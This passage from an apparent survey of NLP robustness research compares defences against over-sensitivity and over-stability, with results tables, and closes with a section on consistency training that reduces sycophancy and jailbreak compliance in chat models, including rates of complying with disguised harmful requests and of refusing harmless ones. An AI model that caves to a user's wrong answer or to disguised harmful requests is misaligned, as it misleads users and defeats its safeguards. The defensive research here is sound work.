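BAT reduced both kinds of error compared with ordinary training in all the cases in the table, but it gives up much of the resistance to synonym attacks that the one-sided methods achieve. For BERT on MNLI, synonym attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time with BAT, compared with 10.6% for SAFER and 21.7% for A2T. For RoBERTa on QQP, BAT lowered the success rate of synonym attacks by only two points from ordinary training. The balance can be adjusted through the weights, since raising α made antonym attacks more successful and raising β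 made synonym attacks slightly more successful. BAT does not remove the trade-off between the two kinds of error, but it can balance them much better than ordinary training or SAFER.

Chen and colleagues tested BAT on WordNet antonyms, which were also used to train it, so the antonym scores do not show that the model reacts better to other changes of meaning. The test also counts the attack as defeated whenever the model's answer changes, even if the new answer is wrong. A model that moves from "entailment" to "neutral" when the correct label is "contradiction" gets full credit. The loss encourages such errors because it pushes the representation away from the original without specifying where it should go.

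### Training against over-stability

Other researchers instead trained models to react more to changes in their input. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, studied systems that write replies in technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. If a user's message changes from "install" to "uninstall", the old reply should no longer fit. They scored replies by their overlap with the real reply in technical verbs and nouns. Adding negation or antonyms to every message did not significantly change the scores of either model they tested, so neither was responding to these edits.

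Niu and Bansal could not train on the changed messages in the usual way, because they had no correct replies to them. They instead added a penalty for each real reply t, original message s and changed message a:

> max(0, M + log P(t|a) − log P(t|s))

With the margin M set to 0.1, the penalty is zero once the real reply is about 10.5% more probable after the original message than after the changed one. After this training, the main model's verb score on negated messages fell from 6.06 to 5.01. The drop counts as success here because the model's replies moved away from ones that no longer fit, but, as with BAT, replies that were merely worse would also lower the score. On normal messages the score was 6.07, slightly above the 5.94 of ordinary training, but human raters preferred the old model's replies in 41% of comparisons and the new one's in 34%.

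They also trained against over-sensitivity, using paraphrases, dropped words and grammatical errors, and this improved replies to both altered and normal messages. They tested each kind of training only on its own kind of change and on normal messages, so their results show that both errors can be repaired but not whether repairing one affects the other.

*Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini et al., 2020) came closer to a cross-test. Its attack replaces names in a question until a model gives its old answer with more confidence than before. For example, one passage says that the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline as San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline became, BERT predicted "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When asked instead what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed to after the Spanish attack, it predicted the same answer with 99% probability. Although BERT had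 trained on unanswerable questions, such attacks succeeded on 54.7% of SQuAD questions with the largest search used to compare defences.

The better defence was to add randomly altered questions to the training data with the label "no answer". This cut the success rate to 18.9%. With names that had not appeared in the altered training questions, the rate was 20.7%, compared with 51.7% under ordinary training. Choosing the most misleading alterations, as adversarial training does, worked less well (28.3%).

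Overall F1 stayed at 76.5, but the score on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2 while the score on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0 to 80.7, so the model had become more likely to decline to answer. On a second dataset, NewsQA, the score on answerable questions instead rose slightly, from 53.1 to 53.6.

Training against over-stability also reduced over-sensitivity, raising F1 on AddSent from 66.0 to 70.3. The two errors probably share a cause, since a model that checks whether the names in a question match those in the passage will reject both a question about Oppenheimer and a distracting sentence about Jeff Dean. In another experiment, each training passage contained only one possible answer of the right type, so a model could answer "how many" questions by finding the only number. When test passages contained several possible answers, the defended model scored 58.9 on numerical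 questions and the ordinary one 48.0. A model trained without that artefact scored 80.5, so the defence recovered about a third of the loss.

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) did find the reverse trade-off in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, a study of the model CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP often overlooks small changes of meaning, so several groups had fine-tuned it on captions with one wrong detail. The three scores for one picture of brown grass were as follows.

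| Caption | Ordinary CLIP | Trained on wrong captions | Trained on wrong captions and paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown grass | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Blue grass (wrong) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| Chestnut grass (a paraphrase) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

The fine-tuned model correctly ranked brown above blue but ranked the paraphrase last, because it had learned to score any changed caption lower. When Kamath and colleagues added paraphrases to existing tests, ordinary CLIP's performance fell by 12.9% and that of the fine-tuned models by up to 38.7%. Training on both kinds of caption kept most of the earlier gains and reduced the new error. But training on paraphrases that reordered a caption helped with other reorderings and not with replaced words, and vice versa, so the type of paraphrase mattered as well as the direction of the training.

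### Evidence from larger models

No one seems to have rerun Chen and colleagues' synonym and antonym tests on the large language models of 2025 or 2026, but both errors persist in some form. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) still describes language models as highly sensitive to rewording that keeps the meaning. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested for the opposite error, missing a small edit that changes the meaning. They reversed key words such as "max" and "min" in 50 programming problems and gave them to six leading models of mid-2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They then ran the resulting programs on the original problems' tests. Only 54% failed, as a correct program for the reversed problem should.

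That 54% is probably too generous, because between 8% and 15% of programs failed even before any change. On the other hand, Ismailov and Asanova made up to ten reversals in a row, and some of these may have cancelled each other out. Versions of the models with extended reasoning did no better. Hiding the name of the function, which often identifies the original problem, made the models more likely to adapt. The models had apparently been matching well-known problems and reproducing the usual solution, a shortcut similar to the artefacts in older datasets.

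The closest experiment to a cross-test on a large model concerns persuasion. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on dialogues in which another speaker disputes an answer. They trained one version only to resist wrong corrections, one only to accept right ones, and one to do both, using a balanced mixture. Before this training, Llama-3.1-70B adopted misinformation in 60.8% of cases. The rate fell to 15.1% with resist-only training and 22.7% with the balanced mixture, and rose to 85.8% with accept-only training. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong corrections, training in only one direction made performance worse in the other. The balanced method raised average accuracy over three models from 48.9% to 63.9%.

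The parallel with over-stability is loose, because here the correct answer stays the same and the model that fails to change its answer was wrong from the start. The results of resist-only training also varied widely between runs. On a separate set of trivia questions, the 70B model's accuracy before any challenge fell from 73.1% to an average of 43.9%, with a standard deviation of 27.8 points over three runs. Some of the harm may therefore come from training runs that damaged the model in general.

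*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports a similar result for reward models. Those built on a 9-billion-parameter network did worse when trained only on pairs of answers that differ in quality than when also trained on pairs whose answers should score alike.

Many newer methods train in one direction only. *RoParQ* (2025) fine-tunes models to answer paraphrased questions consistently, and reports that a fine-tuned model became as consistent as much larger ones. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) applies adversarial shifts inside the network for the same purpose. Consistency across paraphrases is useful, but a model could also become more consistent by paying less attention to the wording of questions, so evaluations should also include questions whose meaning has been changed.

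The two errors need not trade off between models. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared several families of image-caption models and found that the SigLIP family was both less stable under paraphrase and close to chance at telling a correct caption from an altered one. A model that represents meaning poorly makes both errors, and a better model can make fewer of each. The trade-off appears when training changes how sensitive a model is to edits without improving its ability to tell which edits matter.

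### Swaps with the wrong label

A cross-test is useful because it compares the same network, with and without a defence, under the same attack. SAFER made antonym attacks more successful in all six combinations of model and dataset that Chen and colleagues tried, which would be unlikely if it had no effect on over-stability. The size of the effect is much less certain, because nobody relabelled the texts after the words were swapped.

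Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of the antonym swaps leave the right answer unchanged. A model that kept its answer on 65% of these before training and 95% afterwards has improved, but its recorded antonym success still rises by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, as much as BERT's did on MNLI. Similarly, if some synonym swaps do change the right answer, a model that starts keeping its answer on them makes a new mistake but gets a better synonym score. Both kinds of wrong label make a model that has only become less likely to change its answer look as if it had replaced one kind of error with another.

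The attack searches for an antonym that leaves the model's answer unchanged. A good model is most likely to keep its answer when the antonym doesn't affect the correct one, so the successful attacks may contain more mislabelled swaps than a random sample would.

Of these groups, only Welbl and colleagues have counted such cases for changes of meaning. They read 100 successful attacks of each of two types. When the attack replaced names, 84% were valid questions that needed a different answer or had none, and 5% still had the old answer. When it replaced other words of the same grammatical class, which is closer to an antonym swap, only 51% were such questions and 15% still had the old answer. The rest were ungrammatical or made no sense. Chen and colleagues' antonyms are probably cleaner than that, since they come from a dictionary rather than a random draw. To find out how much of the 6-point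 rise is real, people would have to label a few hundred of the swapped pairs, as Tramèr and colleagues had people do for altered digits.

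## Comparisons across many artefacts at once

Experiments with synonyms and antonyms measure the direction of a model's errors, but they can't show whether a model that stops relying on one artefact comes to rely more on another. To test this, researchers have to run each defence on many challenge sets, each built around a different artefact. Many of the defences they have compared this way are designed to stop the model from using a named artefact.

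### Steering with a bias-only model

These methods first train a bias-only model, a deliberately weak model that is given only the artefact. For artefacts in the hypothesis, this can be a classifier that is never given the premise. For word overlap, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a linear classifier with a few simple features, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They then used the bias-only model to help train the main model, which they tested alone.

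Let b be the bias-only model's probabilities for the labels, p the main model's, and y the right label. Two simple ways to combine them are:

> Reweighting: loss = (1 − b_y) · (−log p_y)
>
> Product of experts: loss = −log p̂_y, where p̂_k = p_k b_k / Σ_j p_j b_j

Reweighting gives less weight to examples that the artefact already explains. The product of experts combines the predictions of the main model and a bias-only model, so the main model only has to supply what the bias-only model lacks.

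Suppose two training pairs share a hypothesis containing "not". The bias-only model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, and the main model gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for both pairs. The products are 0.015, 0.045 and 0.32, so the combined probability of contradiction is 0.32/0.38, or 0.84.

| Right label | Ordinary loss | Reweighted loss | Product-of-experts loss |
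|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Entailment | 1.20 | 1.14 | 3.23 |

In ordinary training the two losses are similar. With reweighting, the loss on the pair that goes against the artefact is about six times the loss on the other pair, and with the product it is about nineteen times. The product also changes the direction of the update. On the second pair, ordinary training and reweighting both lower the main model's scores for neutral and contradiction in the ratio 3 to 4. The product lowers them in the ratio 1 to 7, so it mainly lowers the score for contradiction, the answer that "not" suggests.

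Zhou and colleagues' constraints also multiply the model's posterior by a second factor. This factor represents a rule that the answer should follow, and they keep it at test time, whereas the bias-only factor has to be removed then because it represents a rule that the main model should do without.

The product has a justification in probability theory if the artefact and the rest of the input are independent given the label. In that case

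> p(label | input) ∝ p(label | rest) · p(label | artefact) / p(label)

and, when the labels are equally common, the main model can fit the data by learning the first factor.

Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. They added a token at the start of MNLI hypotheses that usually indicated the correct label, and another at the end that showed whether the first was reliable. The bias-only model received only the first token. When the second token marked the first as unreliable, the main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's contribution. Tested alone, the main model then showed the opposite bias, giving the label suggested by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would give it a third.

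Reweighting failed in a different case, when the token ruled out one label but did not identify the right one. The bias-only model gave the right label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights were almost equal. Reweighting reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training and 77.3% for the product.

On real data, reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 69.2%, and the product raised it to 67.9%. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020) trained the two models at the same time and raised the weight to a power, (1 − b_y)^γ. With γ = 2, the weights in the example above would be 0.04 and 0.90. Their method raised HANS accuracy from 61.9% to 69.3%. Used against hypothesis artefacts, it raised accuracy on the hard SNLI items from 80.5% to 83.0% but lowered accuracy on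 the full test set by one point.

### Removing the artefact from the representation

A more drastic method is meant to erase the artefact from the network's internal representation. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) used a network that encodes the premise and the hypothesis as separate vectors. They added a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the hypothesis vector alone, and reversed the sign of the gradient that passes from this classifier to the encoder. The encoder therefore learns to produce hypothesis vectors from which the label is harder to predict. The method is called "adversarial" because the classifier and the encoder are trained towards opposite goals. It does not change the text.

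Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6% on SNLI and from 68.0% to 66.3% on the hard items, where the method should have helped most. A second version replaced some premises with random ones and penalised the network for still predicting the original label. This version scored 78.3% on SNLI and 55.6% on the hard items.

The first version had not removed the information either. Belinkov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its hypothesis vectors. This classifier did nearly as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model, so the encoder had only learned to defeat one particular classifier. The second version hid more of the information, but only at settings that also damaged normal performance.

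Part of the trouble may be that a word such as "nobody" is both an artefact and part of the hypothesis's meaning. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues argue that erasing such features also removes information the task requires. Bias-only methods leave the features in place and change how much the model gains by relying on them. Belinkov and colleagues say the score may be lower because information was lost or because the "hard" items still contain artefacts.

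A closely related method did better on other datasets. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov and colleagues trained on SNLI and improved accuracy on nine of twelve test sets. Eight of these gains were less than two points. The largest, 6.5 points, was on the dataset about semantic roles, where the hypothesis patterns differ greatly from those in SNLI. They chose the method's settings separately for each dataset using its development data, so these estimates favour the method.

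### Three artefacts on one set of tests

In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) made the broadest comparison of methods that target a named artefact. They trained BERT on MNLI with either reweighting (RW) or product of experts (PoE), each time against one of three artefacts: word overlap, patterns in the hypothesis, or sentence length. They ran every model on every test. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except that the average for other datasets includes one score on a different scale.

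| Test | Ordinary training | Overlap, RW | Overlap, PoE | Hypothesis, RW | Hypothesis, PoE | Length, RW | Length, PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| Hard SNLI items | 72.2 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| Misleading hypothesis patterns | 73.9 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| Misleading words across both sentences | 65.4 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 68.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
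| Antonyms and related words | 85.6 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | 81.8 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| Mismatched lengths | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.7 |
| Average of four other datasets | 58.0 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| MNLI (ordinary test) | 83.5 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 80.9 |

The overlap methods raised HANS accuracy by five to seven points. The other methods barely changed accuracy on the tests for the artefacts they targeted. Reweighting against hypothesis patterns gained less than a point on the two test sets built around those patterns, and the product method lowered accuracy on both.

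The side effects were mixed. Both overlap methods lowered accuracy on misleading hypothesis patterns, the product by 3.8 points. That set has only about 370 items, so the drop amounts to some 14 answers. On the 3,200 hard SNLI items, which test the same artefact more reliably, the drop was about one point. The overlap methods improved accuracy on antonyms, so they did not make the model less responsive to changed words.

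Training against sentence length did more damage. It lowered HANS accuracy by four to seven points and MNLI accuracy by about three, and gained half a point on the length test. The bias-only model for length was right only 41.3% of the time, about six points better than always guessing the most common label, so there was little reliance on length to remove.

Liu and colleagues also tried to handle all three artefacts together. They multiplied the three weights for each example, put all three bias-only models into one product, or combined the predictions of the three separately reweighted models.

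| Test | Ordinary training | Multiplied weights | Joint product | Separate models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 54.6 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| Hard SNLI items | 72.2 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| Misleading hypothesis patterns | 73.9 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.9 |
| Misleading words across both sentences | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| Antonyms and related words | 85.6 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | 82.3 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
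| Mismatched lengths | 82.2 | 82.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| MNLI (ordinary test) | 83.5 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 84.5 |

Multiplying the weights may fail because an example can contradict one artefact and fit another. Suppose a pair has high overlap but is not entailed, and the overlap model gives the correct label a probability of 0.1. The pair rightly gets a weight of 0.9. If the hypothesis also contains "not", the hypothesis-only model might give the correct label 0.8, and the length model might give it 0.4. The combined weight is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.11, so training nearly discards an example that could have taught the model about overlap.

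Training separate models avoids this conflict. The combination scored 72.5% on HANS, higher than any of its three members (69.2%, 65.7% and 56.9%), and did worse than ordinary training on only one of the tests above. However, it must run three models for each question, and the comparison does not include an ensemble of three ordinary BERTs. Ensembling does not always help on HANS. In another of the paper's experiments, with larger networks and more training data, combining three copies of one network lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 77.5%.

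Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had more success with a joint product that targeted word overlap and hypothesis patterns together. It raised HANS accuracy from 61.9% to 68.0% and accuracy on hard MNLI items from 77.6% to 78.6%. It uses the same formula as Liu and colleagues' joint product but omits the length model, which had lowered HANS accuracy when used alone. Corrections for two artefacts therefore need not conflict, but adding a third can undo the gain.

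### Synonyms, paraphrases and better models

Liu and colleagues also doubled the training data with automatic rewrites of the hypotheses and ran the same tests. Given its objective, synonym training might reduce reliance on word overlap while leaving reliance on hypothesis patterns intact or increasing it. After they added synonym swaps, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.8% on the hard SNLI items and from 73.9% to 72.0% on misleading hypothesis patterns, which fits the prediction about hypothesis patterns. But accuracy also fell slightly on HANS, from 63.8% to 62.4%, so the predicted reduction in reliance on word overlap did not appear here. Accuracy on antonyms was almost unchanged (85.2%). The swaps were random, unlike A2T's worst-case swaps.

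Wrong labels may account for some of the damage. When three people relabelled a sample of the synonym swaps, their majority vote matched the assigned label for only 82% of them. The match was 93% for paraphrases made by translating the hypothesis into German and back. These paraphrases raised HANS accuracy to 66.5% without much harm elsewhere.

Using a better pretrained network helped more than any of these methods. RoBERTa-large, with ordinary training on the same data, beat BERT on all these challenge sets, scoring 80.0% on HANS, 79.2% on misleading hypothesis patterns and 92.4% on antonyms. None of the methods aimed at a single artefact improved accuracy on every test.

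### How the challenge sets relate to one another

A defence that works on one challenge set may not work on another, even if scores on the two rise and fall together. Liu and colleagues measured which scores do so by training ten different networks three times each and correlating the accuracies. HANS correlated most with the swapped pairs and with the misleading words across both sentences, perhaps because all three depend on how two naturally written sentences relate. Its correlation with the antonym set was comparatively low.

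Most of this probably reflects the general quality of the networks, which ranged from pre-BERT models to RoBERTa-large. The ten networks' published scores correlate at about 0.84 even between HANS and the antonym set.

The correlations also did not predict a defence's effects. The overlap product raised HANS accuracy by 7.2 points, but accuracy fell by about a point on the two sets most correlated with HANS and rose by 2.2 points on the weakly correlated antonym set. Correlations across networks show which tests better networks tend to pass together, but a defence changes one network in a particular way, so its side effects must be measured separately.

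### Smoothness without a named artefact

Cheng and colleagues trained BERT on several tasks with smoothness regularisation, which uses no information about artefacts. The table shows results for random shifts and worst-case shifts (virtual adversarial training) of the word vectors, with either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon (JS) penalty. Scores are F1 for AddSent and BioASQ (a set of biomedical questions) and accuracy for the rest. The model tested on IMDB film reviews was trained on shorter reviews.

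| Test | BERT-base | Random shifts, KL | Worst-case shifts, KL | Worst-case shifts, JS | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 58.4 | 59.9 | 67.7 | 64.6 | 67.9 |
| AddSent | 54.0 | 55.2 | 60.6 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| BioASQ | 57.1 | 59.2 | 60.1 | 61.8 | 63.5 |
| IMDB | 87.7 | 88.7 | 86.7 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 84.8 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| HANS, half the MNLI labels | 51.5 | 53.8 | 54.3 | 52.6 | not tested |

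These results count against a strict version of the claim that each method reduces only one kind of error. Reliance on word overlap makes models over-stable on HANS and over-sensitive on AddSent. The worst-case KL penalty rewards only stability, yet it improved scores on both datasets by more than six points. It also slightly improved MNLI accuracy.

HANS and AddSent both mislead models that rely on word overlap, however, so the method may have reduced only one artefact across two tasks. Cheng and colleagues did not test hypothesis patterns or sentence length, or swap antonyms into inputs that the model had answered correctly. The penalty could still make a model more likely to overlook a changed date or an antonym. No version did best on every dataset. The KL version led on AddSent but lost a point on IMDB, where random shifts gained one.

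The regularised BERT-base also scores nearly the same as ordinary BERT-large on HANS and AddSent. So the penalty may just have made the model better overall, with fewer errors of both kinds.

With half the labels, every version scored close to 50% on HANS, the accuracy expected from guessing, even though the penalty still used the other half of the texts without their labels. MNLI accuracy held up much better, at between 82.7% and 84.4%. The number of labelled counterexamples probably matters here, since MNLI has only 261 to the lexical overlap rule and removing half the labels at random would leave about 130. Smoothness can spread the effect of a labelled example to nearby inputs, but it can't supply the labels that were removed.

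### Letting the loss find the hard examples

Another way to avoid naming the artefact is to look for training examples that the model finds difficult. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, trained the main model, called the learner, against a small network that sets the weight of each example:

> minimise over θ, maximise over φ: Σ_i g_φ(x_i, y_i) · L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

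The learner f_θ is trained to reduce the weighted loss, and the small network g_φ is trained to increase it by giving more weight to high-loss examples. After three normal passes through the data, the learner has learned the common shortcuts, so the high-loss examples tend to be those on which the shortcuts fail. A constant is added to every weight so that easy examples still contribute to training.

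The formula resembles that of Mądry and colleagues, but the inner search chooses among existing examples without altering them, so it can't create an input whose label no longer fits. It can still emphasise examples that annotators mislabelled, since those have a high loss too.

Korakakis and Vlachos trained BERT separately on MNLI, SQuAD, Quora question pairs (QQP) and FEVER, a set of factual claims with evidence for or against them.

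| Task | Ordinary test, before | Ordinary test, after | Challenge set | Challenge score, before | Challenge score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 | 83.6 | HANS | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| FEVER | 85.7 | 85.4 | Symmetric (patterns in claims) | 55.1 | 62.5 |
| QQP | 90.8 | 87.9 | PAWS (word overlap) | 36.0 | 53.7 |
| SQuAD | 88.7 | 86.5 | AddSent | 54.1 | 57.4 |

One method improved all four challenge scores without anyone specifying an artefact, but it somewhat reduced ordinary performance. It beat Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts (66.3%) on HANS. Their product, which uses a model that sees only the claim, did better on the Symmetric set (66.2%), so knowing the artefact still helps in some cases.

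As a control, Korakakis and Vlachos reversed the learned weights, so that the hardest examples counted least. HANS accuracy fell to 59.6%, below ordinary training, which is good evidence that the choice of examples produced the gain. The method also helped larger networks, raising RoBERTa-large's HANS accuracy from 74.9% to 79.1%. When BERT was trained on SNLI, however, the method raised its accuracy on the hard SNLI items only from 81.1% to 81.8%. They also tested each network mainly on the challenge set for its own task, so the table does not show that a single model improved on many artefacts.

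### Why gains are hard to compare between papers

In these papers, the same BERT-base model with ordinary training on MNLI scores from 58.4% to 63.8% on HANS. That 5.4-point spread is larger than some of the reported gains, so comparisons within one paper are much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten passes over the training data, instead of the usual three, significantly improves HANS accuracy in all its settings. A defence that takes longer to train should therefore be compared with a baseline trained for equally long. Accuracy on HANS also varies widely between otherwise identical runs, so a difference between two methods may partly reflect chance.

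HANS also has no development set for choosing a method's settings. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured how much choosing them on the test itself raises the score. Their method scored 69.3% on HANS with γ fixed at 2, and 72.0% when they tried five values of γ and kept the best, so about a quarter of the apparent gain over ordinary training came from choosing γ on the test.

Clark and colleagues' best result on AddSent depended on using test data to choose the strength of a penalty. Their main model sets how much weight the bias-only model gets for each input, and the penalty keeps that weight from falling to zero. F1 rose from 42.5 to 51.8 with the penalty but was 42.3 without it. The plain product, which has nothing to tune, reached 47.2.

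Clark and colleagues also used knowledge of the test to design the bias-only model. They left pronouns and numbers out of its word comparison because the distracting sentences never share these with the question. Without that adjustment, F1 was 48.3. They describe the tuning as a caveat, and someone facing an unfamiliar artefact would have neither advantage. Cheng and colleagues chose their settings using ordinary development data, so their gains are a better guide to what such a person could expect.

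Even a careful comparison shows only that a change in training improved the score on a particular test. On HANS, a model can improve by learning more grammar or by raising its threshold for answering "entailment", and average accuracy does not distinguish between the two. Challenge sets also do not usually record whether the model answered the original input correctly. These tests therefore provide good evidence about artefacts but weak evidence about over-sensitivity and over-stability, which must be measured with matched pairs of inputs.

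### Larger models

Recent comparisons suggest that large language models still have trouble with several artefacts at once. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) tested three models on HANS and on new sets whose items contain three or five artefacts each. Scores were much lower on the new sets, and lowest with five artefacts. Existing debiasing methods generally scored higher than plain prompting but still did poorly on the five-artefact set. Larger models did better, but even one with about 200 billion parameters scored well below what the researchers wanted.

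Methods built on knowledge of an artefact transfer unevenly. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) compared one such method, Razor, with an automatic method that looks for artefacts in the data. Razor did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on PAWS, while the automatic method improved results on both PAWS and HANS.

The type of training also affects robustness to artefacts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned three Llama models on data with planted artefacts. On one instruction-following task with a 90% artefact rate, average accuracy was 32.9% after training on example answers and 39.9% after KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad. Greater size did not help the models trained on example answers, as the one with 70 billion parameters scored 31.4% and the one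 with 3 billion scored 33.8%.

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, tried to remove artefacts after fine-tuning. They split the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix into components and kept only the largest 5% to 20%. They then measured the gap in accuracy between examples that fit an artefact and examples that contradict it. Across four datasets and three models of up to 7 billion parameters, the gap shrank by 23% to 68%, with less than two points of accuracy lost. The smallest reduction was on MNLI.

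Dropping components also moves a model back towards its state before fine-tuning, and Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that this may explain part of the effect. In a test with film reviews, they added a marker that always predicted the label in the training data. The fine-tuned model scored about 51% when the marker was no longer informative, and fully undoing the fine-tuning brought it back to about 87%.

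Their method can run without a named artefact, but the published reductions are best cases. For each model and dataset, they report the share of components that shrank the gap most on the evaluation data within the two-point limit. Choosing that share in the same way would require examples already sorted by whether they fit the artefact.

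## Consistency training of chat models and its transfer between failures

A chat model that answers a question correctly may change its answer when the user favours a wrong one, which is called sycophancy. A model that refuses a harmful request may comply when the user disguises the request, which is called a jailbreak. Both are forms of over-sensitivity, because the model's response changes although the right response stays the same. Consistency training applies the idea of smoothness regularisation to these failures by training a model to respond to an altered prompt as it responds to the clean one.

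### The model's own clean answer as the target

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of the method. The older version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on the model's output:

1. Give the model the clean prompt and save its answer.
2. Pair that answer with the altered prompt.
3. Train the model on these pairs once, with the usual loss on each token (a word or part of a word) of the saved answer.

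Let p₀ be the model before this training and p_θ the model being trained. The loss on a saved answer y is −log p_θ(y | altered). Averaged over the answers that p₀ gives to the clean prompt, it equals

> KL( p₀(· | clean) ‖ p_θ(· | altered) ) + a constant

The constant is the entropy of the clean answers, which training cannot change. BCT therefore penalises the distance between two posteriors, as smoothness regularisation does. However, the altered copy is a real prompt that may differ greatly from the original, whereas smoothness regularisation shifts word vectors by tiny amounts. BCT also keeps the clean answers fixed, so the model cannot lower the loss by moving them towards its bad ones. It needs no labels, because it assumes the clean answer is right and the alteration should not change it.

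Irpan and colleagues introduced the other version, activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the network's internal activations while it reads the two prompts. With h for the vector that the network holds at a given position and layer, the loss is

> the average over shared positions and all layers of ‖ h_θ(altered) − h₀(clean) ‖²

Comparing every position made training unstable, so the loss uses only the longest run of tokens that both prompts end with. It does not involve an answer.

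Before training with this method, the researchers tested whether matching activations would help. They copied the activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the altered one. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying and 65% when they copied only one layer. Copying can't serve as a defence because it requires the clean prompt, but it estimates what ACT could achieve if it reduced its loss to zero.

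### Wrong opinions and disguised requests

To reduce sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained models on questions where the user favours a wrong answer. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer, and its accuracy on the unaltered questions, both in per cent.

| Model | Avoids wrong answer, before | With BCT | With ACT | Accuracy, before | With BCT | With ACT |
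|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

The four Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points with either method. Gemini had less room to improve and gained about three points with BCT and under one with ACT. Training Gemini on its own answers made a large difference. When Irpan and colleagues instead used answers from a much older model, GPT-3.5, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

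In both training and testing, the user's suggestion was always wrong. A model could do well by learning to reject whatever the user suggests, which would be a new artefact, like the last-sentence rule that BiDAF learned from distracting sentences. Accuracy on unaltered questions would not reveal this, because they contain no suggestion. Detecting it would require test cases in which the user is right, as in the persuasion experiments of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, where one-sided training backfired.

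For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples where the model refused a harmful request when it was stated plainly but complied when it was disguised. They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to respond to the disguised request with its answer to the plain one rather than the answer it originally gave. The first two result columns show how often the model complied with disguised harmful requests on two test sets (lower is better). The last two show how often it answered harmless requests that look harmful (higher is better).

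| Model and training | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | XSTest (harmless) | WildJailbreak (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
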